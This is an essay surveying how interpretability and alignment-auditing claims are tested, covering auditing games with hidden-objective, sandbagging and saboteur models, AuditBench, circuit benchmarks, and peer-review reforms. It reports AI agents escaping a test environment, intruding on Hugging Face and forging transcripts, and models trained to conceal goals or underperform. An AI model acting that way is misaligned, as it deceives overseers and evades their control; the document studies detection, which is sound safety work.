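Reading what models write may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted towards work that could help safety now or within 18 months, including monitors that read activations.

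Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate incidents after they happen. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that their evidence was mainly about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

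Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions interpretability, according to Henry. METR couldn't send a prompt to the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators' six days on site gave them far more access than any conference reviewer gets, but they still had to rely on what the agents had written.

Access to the model might not have been enough with current tools. Google DeepMind's team wrote in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long periods in complex environments. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens, and 1,300 such transcripts would produce 6.5 billion. Investigators would have to choose a small sample, and they could miss the important moment, as the NLA did in the blackmail simulation.

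## Blind audits, red-team replications and models with known answers

METR's investigators at OpenAI couldn't say how much they had missed, because nobody had a full record of what the agents had done. To measure how often a method misses something, researchers need a case where one group knows the answer and another has to find it.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created such a case for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, even when this didn't help the user. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the model learned of 52 invented biases that these programs supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. The researchers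 then trained it not to reveal this objective when asked about it. The project took several months.

Four teams spent a few days investigating the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered. The result could also be luck, because if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the fourth team.

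Sparse autoencoders revealed features that were active when the model exploited its objective. But teams could also find the planted material by searching the training data by meaning rather than exact words. Marks later wrote on the forum LessWrong that this search was a good baseline, and he took it as a sign that interpretability beats simpler methods less often than he had thought.

Both approaches benefited from how the researchers had planted the objective. The training data contained documents that described the biases in plain words, and the autoencoder had been trained on those documents too. A developer could also train an autoencoder on its own data, so the test was fair in that respect. But if a model picked up a goal by accident, its training data would probably not contain documents explaining that goal.

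Questioning the model could also work if the investigator controlled the raw text it received. When the researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. At that rate, at least one of 100 independent samples would do so about 70% of the time (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰).

### Agents as auditors

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with interpretability tools and a training-data search found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

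If the attempts had been independent and pooling had lost nothing, four agents would have been enough to reach 43% (1 − 0.87⁴). So either the agents tended to miss the same things, or the pooling step discarded some correct findings. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the rate might be lower on an unfamiliar model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. The researchers trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They made one model for each combination, or 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

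An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best addition raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied fragments of text, which the model under investigation then continued, and it didn't use the investigated model's internals.

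Across five interpretability tools that read or changed activations, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. But on models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

A sparse autoencoder was useful for one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose active features pointed to AI governance. With the text-continuation tool, the agent found it in 15.

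In another case, the agent failed to use good evidence from the autoencoder. The model had a habit of writing code that passed only the given tests, and the active features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues found this problem with several tools, so a tool can do well on its own and still not help an investigator. Much more capable agents are now available, and they might make better use of the same features.

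AuditBench compares interpretability with questioning the model. None of its 13 sets of tools included a search of the training data, so it can't show whether interpretability adds anything to reading that data.

### When some of the models are innocent

AuditBench planted a behaviour in every model and did not penalise the agent for wrong guesses as long as one of its ten guesses was right. The benchmark therefore measures how often a tool helps to find a problem, but not how often it would raise a false alarm about a normal model.

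In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a game to test whether investigators could recognise models that hide their abilities in tests. The UK AI Security Institute organised the game with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, and false alarms decided the outcome. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed, and gave some of the five harmless oddities to confuse the investigators.

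To win under rules set in advance, the investigators had to be at least 90% confident about each underperforming model and at most 50% suspicious of each innocent one, and a referee had to find their evidence clear. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three innocent ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

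Probes did better than questioning. They correctly flagged deception in one of the underperforming models across many tests, but they also flagged the harmless oddities, and the investigators couldn't tell which flags were correct.

After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the two teams tried sparse autoencoders and other kinds of probe, some of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results aren't strong evidence that the investigators could have won with those methods. Most interpretability papers have the same weakness, because their authors know the right answers while they adjust the method.

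Anthropic's investigators did much better in a game about sabotage. Anthropic had cited its pre-release audits as evidence in the pilot sabotage report that METR reviewed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) later tested whether a lighter version of those audits would detect a saboteur. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two innocent ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to reach a verdict on each model.

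Bowman classified all five correctly, which someone guessing at random would do about once in 32 tries. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost it when summarising thousands of them. The audit relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so it isn't evidence for or against interpretability tools.

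| Game | Investigators | Innocent models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | Four human teams | None | Three teams found the objective |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2025 | One team of three or four people | Three of five | One model right, then two |
| Treutlein and colleagues, 2026 | One person with an agent | Two of five | All five right |
| AuditBench, 2026 | An agent, 16 runs per model and set of tools | None of 56 | 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

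Bowman works for Anthropic and helped to write the study. These ties probably had little effect on his verdicts, because he didn't know which models were saboteurs. They are a bigger concern for the test's design, since a company that designs its own test can make it easy. These saboteurs had no training in concealment, a limitation stated in the study's title.

### Are planted properties easier to find?

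In AuditBench, the difficulty of an audit depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has developed an unwanted behaviour without anyone planting it.

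Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones, because this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted behaviours could also be harder to find. Their red team trained models directly to underperform, which may have hidden the problem better than an accident of training would. In particular, the models could underperform without reasoning about it in writing, so investigators had no such reasoning to read.

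A developer therefore can't use a score from one of these games to estimate what share of natural problems a tool would catch. The score is still useful for comparing tools. And if a tool can't find a behaviour that researchers planted with thousands of examples, a developer has little reason to rely on it for something subtler.

An auditing method that works on one model may also fail on another. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the four-team audit using Llama 3.3 70B. In the original model, having it write the user's message revealed the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description of "the assistant" revealed them in 11.4%. Both methods almost never worked on the rebuilt model.

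A sparse autoencoder looked more promising, because one of its features was active when the rebuilt model recommended films for no reason, added needless decimal places or showed several of its other planted habits. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an investigator who looked up its usual meaning might have skipped it. The researchers already knew what the model was hiding when they found the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know.

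### Networks with known circuits

A blind audit tests whether someone can find a behaviour. Many interpretability papers make a more detailed claim, that certain components carry out a task. Checking that claim against the truth requires a network with a known circuit.

Researchers can build a model whose workings they already know. Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows exactly what each part of the network does. These networks are much tidier than ordinary ones, and an interpretability method might work on them only because of that. InterpBench, from 2024, instead trains networks to contain a chosen circuit, which makes their weights look more like those of ordinary networks.

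*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes one InterpBench network alongside four ordinary language models. Researchers submit the circuits their method finds, and the organisers score them on private test prompts. This prevents researchers from adjusting a circuit until it does well on the test.

For the ordinary models, nobody knows the true circuit, so the benchmark uses a version of faithfulness:

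faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

Here m measures how strongly the model favors the right answer, and "nothing" means a circuit with no components. The benchmark calculates this value for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and measures how far the results are from 1, so a distance of 0 is perfect.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. The results include five variants of edge attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much patching each connection in the network would change the output. The variants differ in which values they substitute and how they make the estimate. For the network with a known circuit, the score is an AUC that measures how well a method separates the circuit's connections from the rest.

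| Method | Known circuit: AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2, choosing the right name: distance (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Optimised values | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Values from another prompt, refined at the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Values from another prompt, refined at the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

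The two columns rank the methods differently. Using average values did much worse than the refined input method on GPT-2 but better on the network where the answer was known. This may be partly because the distance score is calculated by replacing the rest of the network with values from another prompt, which favours methods that do the same. The results show that a method with an almost perfect faithfulness score can be worse at finding the true circuit than one with a mediocre score, though one small network isn't enough to establish which method is best in general.

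Three teams entered the competition with eight methods for finding circuits. Several methods matched or improved on the best earlier distances, for example 0.02 instead of 0.03 on GPT-2, but none clearly won. The published results include no scores for the new methods on the network with the known circuit. They therefore show that the new circuits behave slightly more like the full models, but not that the methods are better at finding the right components.

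A second track tested how well methods locate where a model represents a particular variable, such as the continent a city is on. The test patches the supposed representation and counts how often the model's answer changes as predicted. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best earlier method scored an average of 75% for continents, and two new methods from a single team scored 83% and 84%. Selected neurons scored 68% and selected sparse autoencoder features 64%, in line with *MIB*'s finding that these features were no better than neurons.

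The new methods use more flexible functions to find the variable. Arad and colleagues warn that such functions may be able to find almost any feature, including ones that aren't in the model, and they ask for more controls. An untrained network would be an obvious null control.

The known answer is the circuit that the builders put in, but the work on identifiability showed that other circuits in the same network might reproduce the behaviour too. A method that found one of those would score lower even though its answer was correct.

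### Making a claim that can fail

For an ordinary model, researchers can still identify what a claim rules out and test for it. In 2022, Redwood Research proposed a systematic way to do this, called causal scrubbing. An explanation implies that many details of the input don't matter to a given component. If the explanation is right, replacing the component's activations with those from any other input that shares the relevant details should leave the model's performance unchanged.

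Suppose a group claims that an attention head only detects whether a name appears twice in the prompt. The researchers can replace the head's output on one prompt with its output on any other prompt that also repeats a name, even if the names and story differ. They make all the replacements the explanation permits and measure the model's loss. If the loss is normally 1.0, rises to 3.0 when the activations come from entirely random prompts, and is 1.4 after the permitted replacements, the explanation accounts for (3.0 − 1.4) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 80% of the performance.

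This is more demanding than patching a few favourable examples, because the researchers can't choose which replacements to try. But a vague explanation can pass easily. Someone who claims that the head depends on every detail of the prompt permits no replacements, so their explanation scores 100%. Errors in different parts of an explanation may also cancel out in the average. A poor score is therefore stronger evidence against a claim than a good score is for it.

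Researchers can run causal scrubbing on their own explanations, as they can any other test. It forces them to be precise about what they claim, but it doesn't bring in anyone who wants the claim to fail.

### The circuit-tracing replication

Anthropic published a method for drawing attribution graphs, along with ten case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reported the results of a large replication in which several groups reimplemented the method.

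There were three main implementations. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), members of its own fellowship programme led the first, with Decode Research. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and Goodfire built a version for internal use.

These groups reproduced many of the same kinds of findings as the original work on small open models. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B first activated features for Texas and then features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also showed direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model didn't depend entirely on the intermediate step of Texas. Some graphs had components that nobody could interpret, and in many cases the method left too much of the computation unexplained for researchers to trace the important circuit.

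Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied circuit tracing to a task that others had already explained. GPT-2 has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The resulting graph showed features that helped with this, many of them only for particular years, but the overall picture differed somewhat from the earlier account. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in the task.

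The groups found a clearer conflict over addition. Earlier research gave evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show features that act like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the graphs rely on transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, and that transcoders can break up geometric structures such as a helix. Transcoders may give the right output for each prompt without showing how the model adds in general.

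Three separate implementations make it less likely that a coding mistake produced the original results. They offer less protection against a mistake in the shared approach, because all three used transcoders. Several of the contributors, including Lindsey and Ameisen, had also worked on the original method. They still published its limitations in some detail, but a group with no stake in the method might have started with the addition problem and asked whether the graphs were wrong elsewhere.

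The replication also left the claims about Claude 3.5 Haiku untested, because the other groups had no access to its weights.

### How a red-team replication would work

A red-team replication would combine parts of these examples. It would start by turning one published claim into a prediction that could fail. Take the invented group from the beginning, which said that its model uses a direction in layer 15 when it deceives. The two sides might agree that the claim survives only if all of the following hold on 1,000 new prompts written by the replicators:

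- removing the direction cuts the number of lies by at least half
- removing a random direction of the same size cuts it by less than a tenth
- the share of vague answers rises by no more than five percentage points

The third condition matters because a model that becomes evasive also tells fewer lies. The replicators should propose the conditions, since the authors would be tempted to choose ones they expect to meet. The authors could object if a condition misrepresented their claim, and a referee could settle any disagreement before the experiment began.

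The replicators would then need access to the model and enough money to do the work properly. Their fee would be the same whatever they found. If the model were private, the company could let them work on its premises or run their prompts for them. Both sides would agree in advance to publish the result, and the authors could add a reply but not delay publication.

| Part of the procedure | Existing practice | How that falls short |
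| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions fixed in advance | Taylor and colleagues' game had rules for winning and a referee | It tested ways of detecting a problem, not a published claim |
| A team that tries to cause failure | The same game had a red team | The red team attacked the tools of one group of investigators |
| Independent work | EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own code for circuit tracing | Authors of the original method helped to report the results |
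| Payment | Hugging Face gave participants in its ICML event computing credit | $20 won't pay for a thorough test |
| Publication of failures | The Reproducibility Challenge welcomes failed reproductions | Volunteers choose which papers to test |

None of the examples above combines all five parts, so the complete procedure remains a proposal. Farquhar and colleagues came fairly close when they tested the method for finding truth without labels. They worked at a different organisation from the original authors and designed prompts to make the method fail, but they chose the claim and the tests themselves.

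Replicators need more than a different employer to be independent. Two companies may both assume that sparse features are the right units for explaining a network, in which case neither will test it. For a claim based on attribution graphs, the best opponent might be someone who studies the geometry of activations, or someone who thinks searching the training data would work just as well.

The work would also take a lot of time. The investigators in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models, about 70 times as long as the experts in Bai and colleagues' study spent checking one human-written repository. At 240 person-hours per paper, testing 500 accepted interpretability papers a year would take more than 70 people working full time. A company could more easily staff such tests for the two or three claims on which a safety case depends.

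Conferences could use the same procedure on a random sample of accepted papers to estimate how often such claims fail. Testing 40 claims at 240 hours each would take about six person-years. If ten failed, the failure rate among all accepted papers would probably be between 14% and 40%.

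## Journals, refutation tracks and AI reviewers

Nobody will spend 240 hours testing each interpretability paper. Changing how journals and conferences review papers would be a weaker check than a red-team replication, but it would apply to all of them.

### A journal that doesn't ask for importance

TMLR accepts a paper if convincing evidence supports its claims and some readers would want to know the result. The result doesn't have to be important, so authors have less to gain from overclaiming. A conference reviewer might reject a paper as dull if it claimed only that "deception can be read from layer 15", but TMLR could publish it. If the paper instead claimed that the model "uses" the direction, a reviewer could ask for the missing intervention experiment or a weaker verb.

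Reviewers at TMLR also have more time. By default, the journal assigns each reviewer at most six papers a year, while ICLR reviewers had five to review in two weeks. TMLR publishes the anonymous reviews once they have all arrived, and the authors' replies appear immediately, so a policy official can see which claims the reviewers questioned.

It isn't clear that this leads to more accurate papers. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged potentially serious mistakes in a higher share of TMLR papers than of ICLR or NeurIPS papers. But TMLR papers can be longer, which may explain part of the gap, and the checker didn't assess experimental design, where closer attention to claims would probably help most.

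The workload may not stay light. Jessica (2026), a contributor to a statistics blog, reports in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days. That is about 9,600 papers a year. If each paper needs three reviews and each reviewer writes six a year, the journal needs 4,800 reviewers, up from about 1,500. Its new caps on submissions per author will help somewhat.

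### Asking authors about their own papers

Nihar Shah, the TMLR editor who set out to question authors about ten weak submissions, had also run the planted-error experiment at an AI conference. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) describes what happened. One author withdrew, one was too busy and one didn't turn up, so Shah discussed seven papers with their authors, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. For three of the papers, the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a conclusion in the abstract. Shah also found a major error in one paper's main conclusion, which its author later admitted.

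The question about the abstract would suit interpretability papers well, because authors with only a probing result would struggle to identify an experiment that supports the word "uses". But authors who understand their paper perfectly can still overclaim. Burns and colleagues no doubt understood their formula for finding truth without labels, but they claimed too much for it.

From January 2027, TMLR will require some authors to take an automated interview before their paper goes to full review, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). The interview could spare reviewers from reading papers that their own authors don't understand.

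The same announcement makes TMLR less indifferent to a paper's importance. The editors will expect much more ambitious projects, and will treat as a class project any research that someone could do by giving an AI agent a few generic prompts. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* already let the journal reject a class report that re-runs published experiments without drawing a general lesson.

This could discourage some of the most useful checks on interpretability claims. An agent could probably repeat a published analysis on an untrained network with little guidance. If the method finds "deception" there too, the result should interest readers. If it doesn't, the report may seem too modest to publish, and nobody will learn that the original claim passed the test. However, TMLR encourages interpretability researchers to build tools that let readers use their findings. Someone who tries a "deception"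 feature on their own prompts may discover that it only responds to the word "lie".

### Journals run by and for alignment researchers

Alignment researchers are also planning their own venue, the Alignment journal. Its organisers expect few submissions at first, so editors can check the work of AI tools by hand. The organisers are developing a system that looks for mistakes an editor can verify before a paper goes to reviewers. They may also buy specialised AI reports at about $30 each, which reviewers would see only after submitting their own reviews. Withholding the reports until then should reduce the risk that everyone repeats the same objection and misses the same mistake.

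A specialist journal could more easily find reviewers who know that a probe needs a null control. But those reviewers may share the authors' assumptions or collaborate with the authors. The organisers want to use language models to find suitable reviewers in neighbouring fields, which could help with both problems.

The organisers also mention Mirror, an automated journal in which language models carry out and write up interpretability research on other language models. It will presumably produce more claims for people to check.

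### Making criticism easier to publish

Much criticism of interpretability papers appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment researchers. It is public and often comes out months before a conference paper could. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has published comments from outside researchers, some with small replications, beneath several of its papers. These comments are less independent than unsolicited forum posts because the authors invited them.

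In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that public critiques carry too little weight. In one example, Schaeffer posted a public comment arguing that an ICLR submission had suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair rejected the paper, but the conference overruled the decision and accepted the paper as a spotlight. In another, a published critique received only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that there is probably another side to each example and that there is little formal evidence on the subject.

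Under one proposal, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would each create a track for papers that challenge earlier work. Reviewers would ask whether a critique is correct, addresses a central claim, helps future research and changes how the field sees an influential paper. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it concerns.

The track would accept critiques of papers whose numbers are right, which is important for catching overclaims. For example, several papers had reported that patterns like those in mammalian brains emerge naturally in networks trained to keep track of their position. In follow-up work that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, Schaeffer and others found that the researchers' own design choices had produced the patterns. Someone who re-ran the original code would have seen the patterns and might have accepted that they emerged naturally.

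One objection is that conferences already publish important refutations, such as the corrections on fact editing, patching and group operations. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers are harder to publish because reviewers often don't care about the work being criticized or have ties to it. They offer only anecdotes, so it is hard to tell how many good critiques are never published.

Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a team that said a defence against misleading images didn't work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. A track with proper review might catch some errors like these, but its reviewers would be as busy as any others.

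The link to the original paper seems to me the most valuable part of the proposal.

A notice on ICLR's page for "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" would take almost no work to add, and it would warn readers that others had disputed the abstract. A refutation track would do less for obscure papers because its reviewers would favour critiques of influential ones, even though a safety case might rest on a monitoring paper that few people have read.

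NeurIPS has since moved partway in this direction. Besides hosting the Reproducibility Challenge, it has authors choose a contribution type for their paper. Reviewers judge the paper's novelty against that type, which gives negative results a recognised place, according to Voss (2026) in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*. But NeurIPS requires negative results to contradict a popular belief, which still favours refutations of famous claims.

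### What people think of AI feedback

Conferences have tried AI feedback on a large scale, and most of the published results describe how people felt about it. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that checked 234 NeurIPS papers, volunteered by their authors, against the conference's checklist.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) reached many more authors, giving feedback on about 4,500 papers before the ICML 2026 deadline. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 92.1% of the 869 authors who answered a survey afterwards would use it again. Among those with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments.

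The survey can't measure how many errors PAT missed, because the authors don't know. Satisfied authors may also have been more likely to respond. Even if all 869 respondents had experimental results, 31% of them would be about 269 people, equivalent to 6% of the papers. The true share of papers with new experiments could be much higher, but the survey doesn't establish that.

For a week in September, ICLR offered Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to authors submitting to its 2027 conference. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) warn that it may miss real flaws and flag correct statements. Only the submitters see the feedback. That makes it easier for them to accept criticism, but if PAT flags "the model's deception mechanism" and they ignore it, the reviewers won't know.

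The AAAI conference gave reviewers an AI review of every paper. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system reviewed 22,977 submissions in less than a day, at under $1 each. The AI reviews had no scores, and at least two people also reviewed each paper.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

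In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report a stronger result: AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged those human reviews unusually good. They also cite two smaller comparisons at medical journals that reached opposite conclusions, so the result may depend on the models, the field and what counts as a good review.

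NeurIPS is running a randomised trial in 2026. For each paper, it assigns participating reviewers to work alone, to use a language model freely or to use one with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how each was written. This is a fairer comparison than a survey of volunteers, but area chairs can't credit a reviewer for finding an error that the chairs haven't noticed themselves. They may also favour longer reviews, as people did when Shah padded reviews with repetition.

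### How many errors AI reviewers catch

Biswas and colleagues also measured error detection directly by having a language model plant errors in papers from the previous AAAI conference, producing 783 altered versions. They compared how well their system and a single prompt to a language model detected the errors.

| Where the error was | Single prompt | AAAI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
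| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

These rates are far higher than the one in 79 reviews that identified an error in Shah's experiment, but the errors were different, and a language model judged whether each review had found them. An intermediate stage of the system caught 53% of the errors about significance, so some of its correct objections did not reach the final review.

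In July 2026, TMLR announced a trial in which every submission receives one AI review, covering only soundness, alongside the human reviews. The AAAI system's results give the trial some support, because the system did best on correctness and evaluations, the categories closest to soundness. TMLR could test whether such a review catches overclaims by adding some altered papers to the trial, with "can be read from" changed to "the model uses" or the null control removed.

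It would also need to count false alarms. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles that journals such as *Nature* and *Science* had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Published articles can have real faults, so some of the recommendations for major revision or rejection may have been right. But a model that makes them for every paper doesn't help an editor choose which ones to examine.

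Other models are too generous. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, tested six OpenAI models on 137 conference manuscripts from 2017. Four accepted nearly all of them and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds, although the conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. In an earlier comparison, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), models overrated the weaker papers most. Those models are now old, but newer ones still disagree widely. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers scored 150 papers, and their average scores ranged from 3.95 to 8.43.

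Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the research. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that changes to presentation alone raised scores by far more than the normal variation between runs. Clearer writing deserves some credit, and human reviewers probably reward it too. But before submitting a paper, an author can revise it dozens of times to raise a model's score, and the highest-scoring version may be the most confidently worded one.

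### Why a second AI opinion adds less than it seems

In October 2026, a team at the University of Auckland published a study of whether AI reviewers give the same paper the same score each time. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the team collected nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten runs per paper. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers.

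Voss treats this as a serious failure, but ten identical scores is a demanding standard. If every run had the same chance p of giving a paper's usual score, then p¹⁰ = 0.565 and p is about 94%, though this is only a rough guide because papers differ. Each model's scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for at least 91.5% of papers. Some models are less steady. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

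A new model version can also change the standard. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), GPT-6 Sol rated the median paper at the 65th percentile and GPT-6.1 Sol rated it at the 56.5th. The test used only 24 papers, but a conference that relied on such scores would have to use the same version throughout the review period.

For overclaims, shared mistakes matter more than inconsistent scores, because a model can be consistent and still miss the same overclaim every time. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) compared panels of up to eight AI reviewers with human reviewers on 1,404 conference submissions. Eight models together still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. None of six remedies, including a more varied choice of models, both restored independent judgement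 and improved the panel's scores.

A standard formula shows how much correlation can cost. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ, averaging their scores is worth as much as averaging this many independent reviewers:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Four people with an assumed correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 3.1 independent reviewers. Eight models with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6, and adding more models would never raise the total above 3.4. Mueller estimates that eight models score papers about as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

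*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers' written comments on the same paper resembled each other more than human reviewers' did, and that AI reviewers often used identical phrases about very different papers. An editor who sees the same objection in three AI reviews should therefore give it little more weight than if it appeared in one.

AI may be more useful once a person has noticed a problem. The organisers of the Alignment journal report that a system at ICLR 2025 checked more than 20,000 reviews for vague comments and privately suggested improvements, and that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Such a system could prompt a reviewer who wrote "the claims are too strong" to name the claim and the missing experiment. The organisers also describe a proposed AI arbitrator for disputes between authors and reviewers.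 It might help reviewers who would otherwise raise a score just to end the argument, but its proposers tested it on only one rejected paper.

### The options compared

The costs below leave out the work of setting up each scheme.

| Option | Fault it is most likely to catch | Cost | Independence from authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of claims without regard to importance (TMLR) | Wording that goes beyond the evidence in the paper | Volunteers' time, up to six papers a year each | High |
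| Interviews with authors (TMLR) | Papers that their authors don't understand | A meeting per paper, or less if automated | High, since the journal sets the questions |
| Specialist journal (Alignment journal) | Missing controls that a general reviewer wouldn't expect | Editors' and reviewers' time, perhaps $30 for an AI report | Moderate, because the field is small |
| Open commentary | Any fault that happens to interest a specialist | Nothing for the venue, days or weeks for the critic | High on forums, lower when authors invite the comments |
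| Refutations track (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Wrong explanations of correct numbers, in influential papers | Often months of work for the critic, plus review | High, with a right of reply for the authors |
| Contribution types (NeurIPS) | None directly, but failed tests become easier to publish | Very little | Depends on who ran the test |
| Private AI feedback (PAT) | Errors that authors are willing to fix | Free to authors, with computing from Google | Low, because authors can ignore it |
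| AI review for the committee (AAAI, TMLR) | Errors visible in the text, less often missing experiments | From about 6 cents to $1 per paper | High, but authors can tune a paper to please the model |
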